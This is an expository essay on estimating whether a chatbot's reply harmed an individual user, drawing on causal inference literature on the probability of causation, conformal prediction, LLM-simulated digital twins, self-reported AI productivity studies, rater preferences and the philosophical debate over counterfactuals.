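The method requires that the trial and the ordinary data describe the same population, that a response have the same effect whether a person chose it or was assigned it at random, and that the person in question chose in the same way as the others. The data can reveal some violations. For instance, if only 12% of people in the trial got worse under B, but 15% of all people in the ordinary data both chose B and got worse, the two groups would have to differ in some way.

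Tian and Pearl also use the combined data to test monotonicity, the assumption that A never protects anyone. If it holds, the rate of getting worse in ordinary use must lie between the trial's two rates, 20% and 30%. Here the rate is 35%, so A must protect some of the people who chose B.

Data that don't come from a trial can be very misleading. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (Musio and Dawid, 2023) gives an example in which 68% of people have an outcome, whether or not they were exposed. If we assume that exposure was as good as random, the probability of causation is at most 0.47, so the exposure probably wasn't the cause. But the population consists of two groups. Exposure raises the rate from 20% to 80% in the first, where most people are exposed, and lowers it from 80% to 20% in the second, where few are. Taking the groups into account puts the probability of causation between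 0.71 and 1. Tian and Pearl's method, which needs a trial but no information about the groups, puts it at 0.53 or higher.

This method gets its extra information from choices that people make themselves, such as which chatbot to ask or whether to ask one at all. It often adds less for a single chatbot, because among people with identical logs, which reply the system gives is unrelated to how they would fare.

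### Harm that comes sooner

Researchers often compare risks using the *relative risk*, pA/pB, which is 1.5 in the cough example. The lower limit on the probability of causation, 1 − pB/pA, can then be written as 1 − 1/(relative risk). People often treat this limit as an estimate of the probability itself, which *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls a common fallacy. The two are equal if people received the responses at random and monotonicity holds. Without monotonicity, the probability can be higher than the limit, so a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that the probability is below 50%, although some courts use a doubling of risk as a threshold.

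Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, found another reason this number can be too low, even if the exposure never protects anyone. Suppose soldiers were exposed to radiation from a nuclear test and 24 of them develop leukemia within 20 years. Without the exposure, 18 would have. The usual calculation attributes 6 of the 24 cases, or 25%, to the radiation.

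Greenland and Robins describe two ways this could have happened. The radiation might have caused mutations in six soldiers and done nothing to the other 18 who became ill. In that case, 25% is correct. Or it might have brought every case forward by five years. Without it, six soldiers would have become ill after the 20 years were over, and the other 18 within the 20 years but later than they did. The radiation would then have contributed to all 24 cases. Both explanations fit the same counts, and a larger study wouldn't distinguish them without further knowledge of how radiation causes leukemia.

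The cough example has the same problem because it records only whether someone is worse after a month. A person who would get worse on day 25 after B and on day 5 after A counts as "worse either way", with an effect of zero, even though she would get worse 20 days sooner after A. To count that as harm, we need to record when people get worse.

But counting everyone whom an exposure affected can also mislead, because someone who lost an hour counts the same as someone who lost a decade. Greenland and Robins give the example of Tay-Sachs and Huntington's, two genetic diseases that lead to early death in nearly everyone who develops them. Children with Tay-Sachs die very young, while people with Huntington's usually live well into adulthood. Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the average time lost instead, which researchers can estimate if they have a good comparison group. For the cough,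 a trial could report how many days of better health people lose on average because of A.

### When the outcome almost never happens otherwise

The probability of causation can be close to 1 even if a response is almost always harmless. Its lower limit, 1 − pB/pA, depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so it is close to 1 whenever pB is tiny compared with pA, even if pA is itself small.

Musio and Dawid give the example of two 20-year-old men and a Covid-19 vaccine. Sven is deciding whether to get vaccinated and worries about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Data from the Nordic countries put his risk within 28 days of vaccination at about 3 in 10,000, so he has little reason to worry. Anders has already had the vaccine and developed myocarditis. If vaccinated and unvaccinated men were otherwise alike, the same data imply a probability of at least 0.97 that the vaccine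 caused it, because so few unvaccinated men like him develop the condition in any 28 days.

Chatbots can cause outcomes of this kind. Suppose a chatbot invents a restaurant, and a user drives for an hour to the address and finds only a parking lot. If the chatbot had said it didn't know of a restaurant, almost nobody would have driven there. So we can be nearly certain that the answer caused the trip, even if only one user in 10,000 ever acts on such an answer.

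A worsening cough differs from the trip because many coughs get worse whatever advice people get. Describing the outcome in more detail, for example as "got worse after canceling an appointment because of the chatbot's answer", would bring the probability of causation close to 1, since hardly anyone would fit that description after B. But this would only show that the answer led her to cancel the appointment. Her cough might have gotten worse even if she had kept the appointment.

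## Can predictions, simulated users or the user's own account fill the gap?

The trial's rates show only that the probability that response A made the woman's cough worse is between one third and 1. A more direct approach is to estimate her missing outcome under B. A statistical model could predict it from her records, a language model could play her part and react to B, or she could say what she thinks would have happened. All three methods give an answer, but it is hard to check whether it is right for her.

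### Predicting the missing outcome

Suppose the outcome is a symptom score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The woman received A and scored 7 a month later. A model trained on people who received B predicts that someone with her age, symptoms and medical history would have scored 4. Such models make errors, so we need a range around the 4. *Conformal inference* is a way of getting that range from the model's past errors, and Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, adapted it to individual effects. In its simplest form, it works like this:

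1. Train the model on some of the people who received B in a randomized trial.
2. Use it to predict the scores of 99 other people who received B, and record how far off each prediction was.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th. Say it is 3 points.
4. Add and subtract 3 from the woman's predicted score. Her score under B would then have been between 1 and 7.
5. Subtract this range from her actual score of 7. The effect of A on her is then between 0 and 6 points.

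The method works because random assignment makes the people who received B comparable to those who received A. If we rank the model's error for the woman with the other 99, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This is true however bad the model is, although a bad model produces wider ranges. Lei and Candès also let the width vary from person to person, and they reweight the data when treatment was not randomly assigned. For someone who has not yet read either response, both outcomes are missing, so the method combines two ranges and the result is usually wider.

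### Why 95% of people is not 95% for her

The ranges are guaranteed to contain the true effect for at least 95% of people on average. For any particular person, the chance that the range is right, given what we know about her, may be lower than 95%.

In the angel's table, for example, eight of the ten people stay well under B, so predicting "well under B" for everyone is right for 80% of them. That is good enough for a method that promises 80% coverage. But for Persons 1, 2 and 3, who get worse under A, the prediction implies that A caused the harm, which is true only of Person 1. The method is therefore right for only a third of the people who would have reason to complain about A.

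Coverage can also be poor for people with certain recorded characteristics. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects*, compared methods with a 90% coverage target on simulated data, where they knew every individual effect. One method covered 94.5% of the effects overall, but only 62.3% in the tenth of the population where it did worst. Lei and Candès's method covered 87.3% overall and 57.9% in its worst tenth. These methods missed most often for people whose effects varied the most.

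Delbianco and Tohmé's own method gives more weight to the errors of people who resemble the person in question. It raised coverage in the worst tenth to 98% with ranges of similar length, but 4.7% of its ranges were infinitely wide because too few similar people were available. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), without further assumptions, a method can guarantee coverage for every set of characteristics only if its ranges are infinitely wide on average. Lei and Candès accept that we can infer little from their guarantee about the range for a given patient, though in their simulations coverage stayed fairly even across different kinds of people.

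The errors can also occur for exactly the people who were affected most. *On the relationship between prediction intervals, tests of sharp nulls and inference* (2025) gives an example in which a treatment doubles everyone's score, so the effect on each person equals the score they would have had without it. Those untreated scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A range of 1.96 on either side of a person's observed score contains the effect for 95% of people. The other 5% are those whose effect is larger than 1.96 in either direction.

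For yes-or-no outcomes, the method is usually uninformative. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, proved that if the rates under both treatments are between 5% and 95%, the only range sure to cover 95% of individual effects runs from −1 to +1, which includes every possible effect. The cough trial's rates were 30% and 20%, so this result would apply even if the trial had unlimited participants. We can rule out −1 because the woman received A and got worse, but that doesn't require a model.

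For rare outcomes, a valid range can be very narrow and still useless to the person who asks. Zhang and Richardson show that if the two rates add up to 5% or less, "no effect" is a valid 95% range. Suppose again that a chatbot invents a restaurant and one user in 10,000 drives there. "No effect" is the right prediction for almost everyone, but it is wrong for the user who made the drive.

These ranges are more useful before a decision than after one, because a doctor or company deciding for many people can accept being wrong about some of them. But the ranges are often too wide to support a conclusion. Lei and Candès applied their method to data modeled on a large trial of a program about students' attitudes to learning. They found some ranges entirely above zero, but only after lowering the coverage below 75%.

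### Language models that play the user

A language model can also simulate a person. Researchers put information about someone into the prompt, such as their age and politics or an interview transcript, and instruct the model to answer as that person would. They often call the result a *digital twin*.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built such simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and then filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to play each person. The table shows how often different methods matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.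 The model did not see the answers it had to predict.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic characteristics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

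The interviews helped. With only demographic information, the model did about as well as always giving the most common answer. With all the information, it came within 7 points of people's agreement with themselves. Researchers sometimes report accuracy as a share of that agreement, and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites 85% for interview-based simulations. Always giving the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale (59.3 / 79.5), so 85% is less impressive than it sounds.

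Some of this success came from information already in the interviews, which included the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The model did worse at predicting what people did when money was at stake. In the games, none of the prompted simulations was reliably closer to people's choices than the average choice was.

Personal data improved other twins even less. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins based on rich individual data had an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins based only on demographics and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's real answers averaged about 0.2. The test questions differed from those in the background data, which may be one reason personal details helped less than in Park and colleagues' survey.

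A simulation can describe groups well with little information about the people in them. The European system used no interviews or individual records, yet it got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time on opinion surveys. That might be very useful to a polling company, but it would not help anyone decide how one member of a group would have answered.

Simulating the effect of a response is harder than simulating a single answer, because it requires two answers from the same person, one under each response being compared. If a simulator were right about 73% of people under each response, it could be right about both answers for anywhere from 46% to 73% of them, depending on how many people it got wrong both times.

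Park and colleagues could check simulated effects only as group averages. In the five experiments, the best-informed simulations ranked the effects in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.92, but exaggerated their size by a median factor of 4.9. For simulations given only demographics, the factor was 8.2. In one experiment that had almost no effect on the real participants, the demographic simulations showed a significant positive effect and the survey-based ones a significant negative effect. Five experiments are too few to establish how well this would work elsewhere, and a simulator that inflates effects is unreliable for deciding whether one message mattered.

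### Matching what happened does not test what didn't

When a simulator correctly predicts what someone did after reading a response, this tests only the part of the simulator that deals with that response. Suppose a digital twin reads A, puts off the doctor and reports a worse cough, just as the woman did. That match doesn't show that the twin's behavior after reading B is what hers would have been.

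Suppose two simulators try to complete the observer's table of ten people. Both reproduce all ten outcomes that the observer saw, and both give the correct rates of 30% under A and 20% under B. They could still disagree about who was harmed:

| | Person 1 under B | Person 2 under B | Whom A harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator | Well | Worse | Person 1 |
| Second simulator | Worse | Well | Person 2 |

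The angel's table shows that the first simulator is right, but we could not learn this from any observation, because both people received A. Researchers can and should test a simulator on other people who received B, since one that fails there is not worth consulting. But passing this test would show only that the simulator predicts conditional averages well.

The simulator would also have to predict the woman's health, not only her behavior. A language model that imitates her might reasonably guess whether she would have called a doctor after reading B. But whether her cough would then have cleared up depends on her lungs, and an interview about her life and opinions provides little information about them.

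### How well do people judge AI's effect on them?

The woman knows things about herself that no record contains, so we could ask her. Several studies have compared people's beliefs about an effect with the effect measured in an experiment.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, run at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer on average with AI.

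The developers judged time fairly well in general. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. The measured times also came from the developers' own reports, which the researchers could compare with screen recordings. These reports were good enough to estimate the effect of AI, even though the developers' beliefs about that effect had the wrong sign. Each task was done either with AI or without it, so nobody saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and it may be easy to mistake easier work for faster work.

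The trial used tools from early 2025, so it does not show that AI slows programmers down today. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers from the original trial (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The belief that AI saves time may therefore be correct now, even though it was wrong in the first trial.

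Even if people misjudge how much AI will help, they may have some idea of which tasks it will help with more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase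 in value.

### Asking a better question

Some of the error comes from how researchers ask. A 2017 poll in Alabama asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Senate candidate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, suggest that many of these voters meant they supported Moore anyway and were using a question about change to express their overall opinion.

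Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their current opinion, then asking what it would have been if they had not known the information. In potential-outcomes terms, the second answer is a guess at the missing outcome. Subtracting it from the first gives the effect the person believes the information had.

Both kinds of question were tested against randomized experiments. In one experiment, people read about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator accused of sexual harassment, and rated their support on a 7-point scale.

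| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer when asked about change | Less likely to support him (87%) | No change (57%) |
| Effect that people believed in, from the two-part question | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Effect measured by the experiment | 0.02 | −2.01 |

The direct question gave almost the opposite of the true result. The accusation greatly reduced Republicans' support for Cornish and had no clear effect on Democrats' support, which may already have been low. The two-part question pointed to the right party, but its estimates were off by half a point for Democrats and almost a full point for Republicans. Across 20 comparisons of this kind, the direct question gave the wrong sign 12 times and the two-part question 3 times. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* does not change these figures.

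So we should ask the woman how her cough is now, and then how she thinks it would be if the chatbot had told her to see a doctor, rather than asking, "Did the chatbot's answer make your cough worse?" But Graham and Coppock call the result a measure of people's beliefs about effects, not of the effects themselves. Their experiments compare averages, so they can show that some people guessed wrong without showing who did. Even if the average guess were exactly right, individual errors could be canceling out.

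### When a person can name the moment

Testimony matters most when the stakes are high and experiments are hard to run. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them, or 3%, credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the thirty would have stopped having these thoughts without Replika. It also could not reach anyone who had died or had given up the chatbot after a bad experience. The 3% therefore can't be used to estimate the share of users Replika helped or harmed.

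That reason doesn't justify dismissing all thirty accounts. A statement that Replika made someone feel better over several months is much like the developers' belief that AI saved them time. A student's account of being in danger one evening, reading a particular message and calling a friend because of it is better evidence. The student doesn't have to compare two long stretches of life, only to say what they were about to do and why they did something else.

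Graham and Coppock accept that some missing outcomes are easy to fill in. If a skydiver lands safely with a parachute, we know well enough what would have happened without one. A person's next action can sometimes be almost as clear. Suppose the woman had the clinic's booking page open and closed it after the chatbot told her that her cough could wait. She has good reason to say she would have booked an appointment if the chatbot had told her to see a doctor.

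Her account can then be combined with data from other people. In the earlier example, 40% of people who delayed seeing a doctor got worse, compared with 15% of those who didn't, and A could affect the cough only by causing a delay. If she is right that she delayed only because of A, and nothing else links people's readiness to delay with how their coughs develop, then the lower limit on the probability of causation rises from one third to

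1 − 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.625

and A more likely than not made her cough worse. If we were only 80% sure that she was right, the limit would be 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. She can't tell us whether a doctor would have cured her, but she can tell us about the step that she was in a position to observe, and the trial data can supply the rest.

Her memory could still mislead her. Graham and Coppock cite research showing that people remember their past attitudes as more similar to their present ones than they really were. Now that her cough is worse and she wishes she had seen a doctor, she may remember being closer to booking than she was. Her browser history or a message to a friend from that evening would be more reliable than an interview a month later, because both were recorded before she knew how things would turn out.

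### Raters see both texts but neither outcome

AI companies collect a lot of data by showing raters two replies to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that raters tend to prefer. This seems to avoid the fundamental problem, since one person sees both replies at about the same time.

Showing a rater both responses largely fills the gap when the outcome is approval, because we can observe how much the rater likes each one and therefore how much the two ratings differ. But in the cough example, the outcome is the person's health a month later, which the rater doesn't see under either response. The user at least finds out what happened after the response she received.

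Raters can prefer the response that has the worse effect. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A because it is short and reassuring. A company that trained its chatbot on these preferences would make it give A more often and, judging by the trial, more people would get worse. Seeing both texts can also change how a rater judges each of them. Raters may find "it can wait" careless when they read it beside the advice to see a doctor, but a user who reads only A has nothing to compare it with.

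In their 2025 paper *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Katarzyna Kobalczyk and Mihaela van der Schaar use causal analysis to ask when a model trained on past preferences can reliably predict preferences for new prompts and replies. Such a model may give weight to a feature, such as length, that only tends to accompany what raters like. Raters also differ, and factors specific to each user can distort the comparison. For example, people who ask about medical symptoms may have different tastes from people who ask for jokes. Solving these problems would give a company a better estimate of what makes people approve of a reply, but would not show how the reply affects them.

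Ratings are better evidence about effects when the rater has relevant knowledge. Suppose a doctor prefers B because a cough that won't clear is sometimes serious. The doctor is predicting from what happened to earlier patients, and a trial could test whether such predictions are right on average. A company could also wait a month and ask users how they are. It would then have outcomes instead of approval, but each user would have read only one response.

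## Is there a fact about what would have happened?

Predictions, simulated users and the woman's own testimony are all ways to estimate how her cough would have turned out if the chatbot had told her to see a doctor (response B). They assume that there is something to estimate, which some statisticians and philosophers doubt. Their doubt is easy to confuse with two weaker claims:

- Nobody observed how she would have fared under B. This is true of everyone who received A.
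- No data could identify how she would have fared. Even unlimited trial results leave the probability that A made her worse anywhere from one third to 1.
- There is no fact about how she would have fared, so "she would have stayed well" and "she would have gotten worse" are both untrue.

An outcome that nobody observed may still be identifiable. For example, an engineer can restore a snapshot of a program to find out what a different patch would have done. There may also be facts that no data could identify. Julius Caesar either dreamed on his tenth birthday or didn't, though nobody will ever know which. That is a fact about what happened, but the response types in the cough example also assume facts about what would have happened, because they give each person a definite 0 or 1 under a response that the person never received.

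### Dawid's case against fixed outcomes

The statistician Philip Dawid made the best-known attack on this assumption in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000). He argued that counterfactuals are "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for working out the likely effects of a treatment. The conclusions may depend on assumptions about the outcome that didn't happen, and nobody can check those assumptions.

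Dawid also called fixed potential outcomes fatalistic. Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, compares them to two cards dealt face down to each person, one for each treatment. Receiving a treatment turns over its card, which already had the result on it. If the course of a cough depends partly on chance, there may be no such card, and the woman could have either gotten worse or stayed well after reading B.

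Dawid also complained that the cards add nothing testable. He proposed a rule, which he called Jeffreys's Law, that two models should lead to the same conclusions if no observation can distinguish them. The two groups of ten people in the cough example break this rule because their rates are the same, but A harms one person in the first group and three in the second.

His alternative uses a single outcome, Y, with one probability distribution for people who receive A and another for people who receive B. In the cough example, the chance of getting worse is 30% with A and 20% with B, which is all the company needs to know to choose between the responses. Individual effects aren't part of the model, so no data are missing and the fundamental problem doesn't arise.

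Using chances instead of fixed outcomes seems to lose very little for averages. Pearl and a colleague used fixed outcomes to work out limits on a drug's average effect in trials where some patients don't take their assigned treatment. Dawid and Musio point out that Dawid later derived the same limits from chances alone.

The objection is still current. Battey and Edgar, in *Treatment Effect*, repeat the criticism that nobody can falsify claims about inherently unobservable things. They also note that two standard textbooks define potential outcomes differently. Imbens and Rubin treat each person's outcome under a treatment as fixed, while Miguel Hernán and James Robins treat it as random.

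### Blame needs the other outcome

In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (2000), a reply published with Dawid's paper, Pearl objected that this approach leaves out questions such as "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" Like the woman's question about her cough, this is a question about the probability of causation. Dawid's two distributions don't give this probability, because it concerns the outcome that someone who received A would have had under B. Questions of blame, credit and explanation all have this form. Pearl challenged Dawid to express the probability without counterfactuals.

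Pearl also rejected the charge of fatalism. A fixed pair of outcomes looks fatalistic if we attach it to a person's name, as if she were doomed to react in a certain way, but more reasonable if it depends on everything that might affect her cough, including what happens after she reads the reply. On this view, nature's laws are deterministic and we use probabilities only because we don't know all the conditions. Pearl thought only quantum phenomena might conflict with it.

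On testability, Pearl compared counterfactuals to Ohm's law, which gives the voltage a resistor would have had at a different current, though nobody can measure it at both currents at once. Similarly, the claim that aspirin cured someone's last headache implies that it will help with the next one, which researchers can test by following people through many headaches.

This reply is only partly convincing. Ohm's law works because a resistor behaves the same way each time, and we don't know whether coughs and headaches do. Pearl's repeated trial also needs people's characteristics to stay the same, and it tells us directly only about future headaches. Dawid and Musio think it would usually be unreasonable to expect the same result every time the same person takes the same treatment. But varying results don't prove that chance is involved, because the same person a month later is a different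 unit and may have a different fixed outcome.

Pearl also argued that if a conclusion has practical consequences, we can use them to test it, but this doesn't follow. A court may order a company to pay damages because of what would otherwise have happened, but nobody can use the payment to check whether the court was right.

Researchers in Rubin's tradition defended potential outcomes too. In the same discussion, Robins and Sander Greenland presented a version in which the outcomes are random, and Lin reads them as accepting that determinism is a problem. Pearl pointed to the framework's record, writing that statisticians could have derived its main results without counterfactuals, but "they simply were not" derived that way. That record is a good reason to use potential outcomes as a tool, but a weaker reason to believe that every person has two of them.

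Dawid has since accepted part of Pearl's case, and Dawid and Musio use counterfactuals to study the causes of effects. The two sides still disagree about medical decisions, where *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) calls the approach of Pearl and others "dangerously misguided". On blame, both sides now agree that the woman's question requires a counterfactual, but the question may still have no definite answer.

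### "Would" and "might"

Philosophers had a similar argument decades earlier. Robert Stalnaker held in 1968 that one of these two sentences must be true: "If she had received B, she would have stayed well" or "If she had received B, she would not have stayed well." This principle is called *conditional excluded middle*. David Lewis rejected it in 1973. Applied to the cough, his argument, as Lin sets it out, goes like this:

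1. Suppose that under B she would have had a 20% chance of getting worse and an 80% chance of staying well.
2. Then she might have gotten worse under B.
3. It would be absurd to say that she would have stayed well but might not have. So it is false that she would have stayed well.
4. She might also have stayed well, so by the same reasoning it is false that she would have gotten worse.

Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false because the world is full of chance. If physics leaves a tiny chance that a dropped cup won't fall, then "if she had dropped the cup, it would have fallen" is false. By this standard, almost all everyday claims of harm are false too. People could still say that the cup would almost certainly have fallen, which is usually all they need.

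Stalnaker replied in 1981 that it can be indeterminate which of the two sentences is true, even though one of them is. That preserves the principle, but it doesn't help much with the cough, because if it is indeterminate whether she would have stayed well, there is still no definite 0 or 1 to write under B.

### Chances instead of fates

The main alternative gives each person a chance of the outcome under each response. Lin replaces each card with a shuffled deck. Suppose the woman has a deck of ten cards for each response, with three cards marked "worse" in A's deck and two in B's. The chatbot's response determines which deck a card is drawn from, and nothing settles the result before the draw. Her individual effect is now the difference between her two chances of getting worse, 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Fixed outcomes are the special case in which every deck has a single card.

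*A counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021), a post on Gelman's blog, presents an example from the biostatistician Andrew Vickers. Everyone throws two coins, and anyone who gets at least one head is executed. Taking away one coin lowers the chance of death from 75% to 50%. Vickers says this doesn't divide people into hidden types who would or wouldn't respond to losing a coin. Gelman replies that it still seems possible to define potential outcomes. In *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez SUTVA is mostly not necessary* (2026), Gelman agrees with Spiegelman that real outcomes are a matter of chance.

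Everyone in the cough trial may have a 30% chance of getting worse under A and a 20% chance under B. But the trial's rates also fit the possibility that each person's outcome under each treatment is fixed, as in the first group of ten people, where three get worse under A and two under B. To tell these possibilities apart, we would have to put the same person back in the same moment several times and see whether the result varied.

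A company has the same reason to prefer B in both cases, but the effects on individuals differ. If each person's outcome was fixed in advance, A harmed one person in ten and made no difference to the rest. If everyone had the same chances, A raised everyone's risk by 10 percentage points. "A harmed her" could then mean only that A exposed her to a greater risk, which is equally true of someone whose cough cleared up.

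If outcomes are a matter of chance, a response can also have the same effect on everyone without being all or nothing, but whether the effect is the same depends on the scale we use. Battey and Edgar prefer a scale based on odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Raising a risk from 20% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 1.7. If A multiplied everyone's odds by that much, a person with a 2% risk under B would have a risk of about 3.4% under A, an increase of 1.4 percentage points rather than 10.

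Lin uses the decks to answer a possible argument for fixed outcomes. Perhaps we should believe in fixed outcomes because they are part of a very successful theory of causal inference, which was recognized by the 2021 Nobel Prize in Economics. One study used the Vietnam draft lottery to estimate how military service affected men's earnings. The standard method is to divide the lottery's effect on earnings by its effect on service, and to interpret the result as the average effect on men who would serve if drafted and not otherwise.

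Lin proves that the same calculation gives a meaningful average if each man has only a chance of serving, provided that being drafted makes no man less likely to serve. The average gives more weight to men whose chances changed more. If the draft raised one man's chance of serving by 80 percentage points and another's by 20, the effect on the first man gets four times the weight. So the theory's success with averages is little evidence that there is a fact about what would have happened to each man.

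### What Beckers removes and keeps

Replacing fixed outcomes with probabilities doesn't settle the woman's question, because she wants to know about a single outcome. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) offers a compromise between Dawid's and Pearl's views that allows such questions without assuming that the world is deterministic.

When a model gives only the chances of an outcome, Pearl adds a hidden *response variable* that specifies each unit's response type. The outcome is then fixed, and all the uncertainty is about the hidden variable. Beckers argues that response variables don't always exist if they are supposed to be real properties of people, and that if they are only a mathematical convenience, Pearl is treating a feature of the notation as a feature of the world.

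The first part of the dilemma rests on a proof. Suppose that, at the finest level of detail, a cough is in one of three states, which lead to quick recovery, slow recovery or getting worse. A doctor's record shows only whether it is in the first state. If it isn't, the record leaves it to chance whether the patient recovers slowly or gets worse. To remove the chance, Pearl would need another real property that can vary independently of the record. That property would have to vary even among coughs in the first state, but that state can't be divided any further, so no such property exists.

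This proves less than it might seem to, because the cough's full state still determines the outcome in the example. Beckers answers that there is little scientific evidence that everything is deterministic, and that even if it were, "if she had received B" doesn't specify an exact physical state. She could have read B a second earlier or in a slightly different mood, and some of these possibilities might end with a worse cough. Pearl himself concluded in 2017 that exact answers about such loosely specified changes depend on ad hoc assumptions.

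Beckers therefore drops universal determinism and any variable that doesn't stand for something real. He keeps Pearl's procedure of holding the background conditions fixed, changing the response and calculating what follows. If real conditions determine the outcome, he gets the same answer as Pearl. If the model includes every real cause and the outcome still depends on chance, Beckers treats the outcomes under A and B as independent draws. Knowing that she got worse after A then doesn't change her own chance of getting worse under B. If that chance was 20%, the probability that she would have stayed well is 80%.

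The draws are assumed to be independent because only one of them ever takes place, so a link between them would not correspond to anything real. Beckers shows that a 2024 proposal by Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern is equivalent, and that Dawid, Robins and Greenland had all suggested the same assumption in 2000.

The answer of 0.8 looks much more precise than a range from one third to 1, but only because we assume that we know her own chances. The table applies Beckers's rule to four populations that would all give the trial's rates of 30% and 20%.

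| What lies behind the rates | Individual effects of A | Probability that someone who got worse after A would have stayed well under B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a chance of 0.30 under A and 0.20 under B | +0.10 for everyone | 0.80 |
| Half have chances of 0.50 and 0.10, and half have chances of 0.10 and 0.30 | +0.40 for half, −0.20 for half | 0.87 |
| Fixed outcomes, as in the first ten people | +1 for 10%, 0 for 90% | 0.33 |
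| Fixed outcomes, as in the second ten people | +1 for 30%, −1 for 20%, 0 for 50% | 1 |

Beckers accepts that it can be very hard to know whether a model includes every cause, and considers the method most useful for systems people have built, such as computer programs. The method therefore suits a chatbot's choice of words better than it suits a cough, but the answer for a chatbot still depends on whether we treat its random number generator as part of the system.

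### When a second draw gets the credit

Even if we knew her chances, 0.8 would be a poor measure of how much A was to blame. Suppose A and B both carried a 30% risk for everyone, so the choice between them changed nobody's chances. By the same rule, someone who got worse after A would still have had a 70% chance of staying well under B, because B would have meant a new draw.

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) illustrates this with a player who must spin and fire one of two revolvers, one with six chambers and one with seven, each holding a single bullet. Choosing the six-chamber gun raises the risk of death by only 2.4 percentage points, from 1/7 to 1/6. If the two spins are independent, someone who dies with the six-chamber gun would have had a 6/7 chance of surviving with the other. But someone who dies with the safer, seven-chamber gun would also have had a 5/6 chance of surviving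 with the more dangerous one. So when outcomes depend on chance, "she would probably have been fine with B" is not enough to show that A was harmful. We also need to know whether A raised her risk.

The answer also depends on which chance events we carry over from the actual world. In Vickers's example, someone throws two coins and dies if either lands heads. Suppose they die, and we ask whether they would have survived without the second coin. If the first coin would have landed the same way, they would have survived only if the throws were tails and then heads. That is one of three equally likely fatal combinations, so the probability of survival is 1/3. If we imagine a new throw of the first coin, it is 1/2.

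Dawid and Musio say that deciding what to carry over is "a matter of imagination rather than science", and that it should depend on the purpose of the question. Their example is the US states that sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, claiming the companies had hidden the dangers. If the companies had been open, more people would have quit and lived longer, which might have cost the states more. Dawid and Musio suggest that to make sense of the claim, we have to imagine people who were healthier but lived no longer than they actually did.

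These choices matter much less when the bad outcome would almost never have happened otherwise. For the user who drove to a restaurant that the chatbot had invented, the probability of staying home after an honest answer is close to 1, whether we think in terms of fates or chances and whichever chance events we carry over.

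## Should harm to individuals count when it cannot be observed?

Suppose the company behind the cough chatbot is choosing between response B, which tells people to see a doctor this week, and a new response C, which tells them to go to a walk-in clinic today. In a large trial, 20% of people get worse after B and 15% after C, so C is better on average. But some people who would have stayed well after B may catch an infection in the clinic's waiting room, and the company might think it worse to make someone ill than to fail to prevent an illness. The trial results are consistent with both columns of this table.

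| | If C harms nobody | If C harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Worse only under B (rescued by C) | 5% | 20% |
| Worse only under C (harmed by C) | 0% | 15% |
| Worse either way | 15% | 0% |
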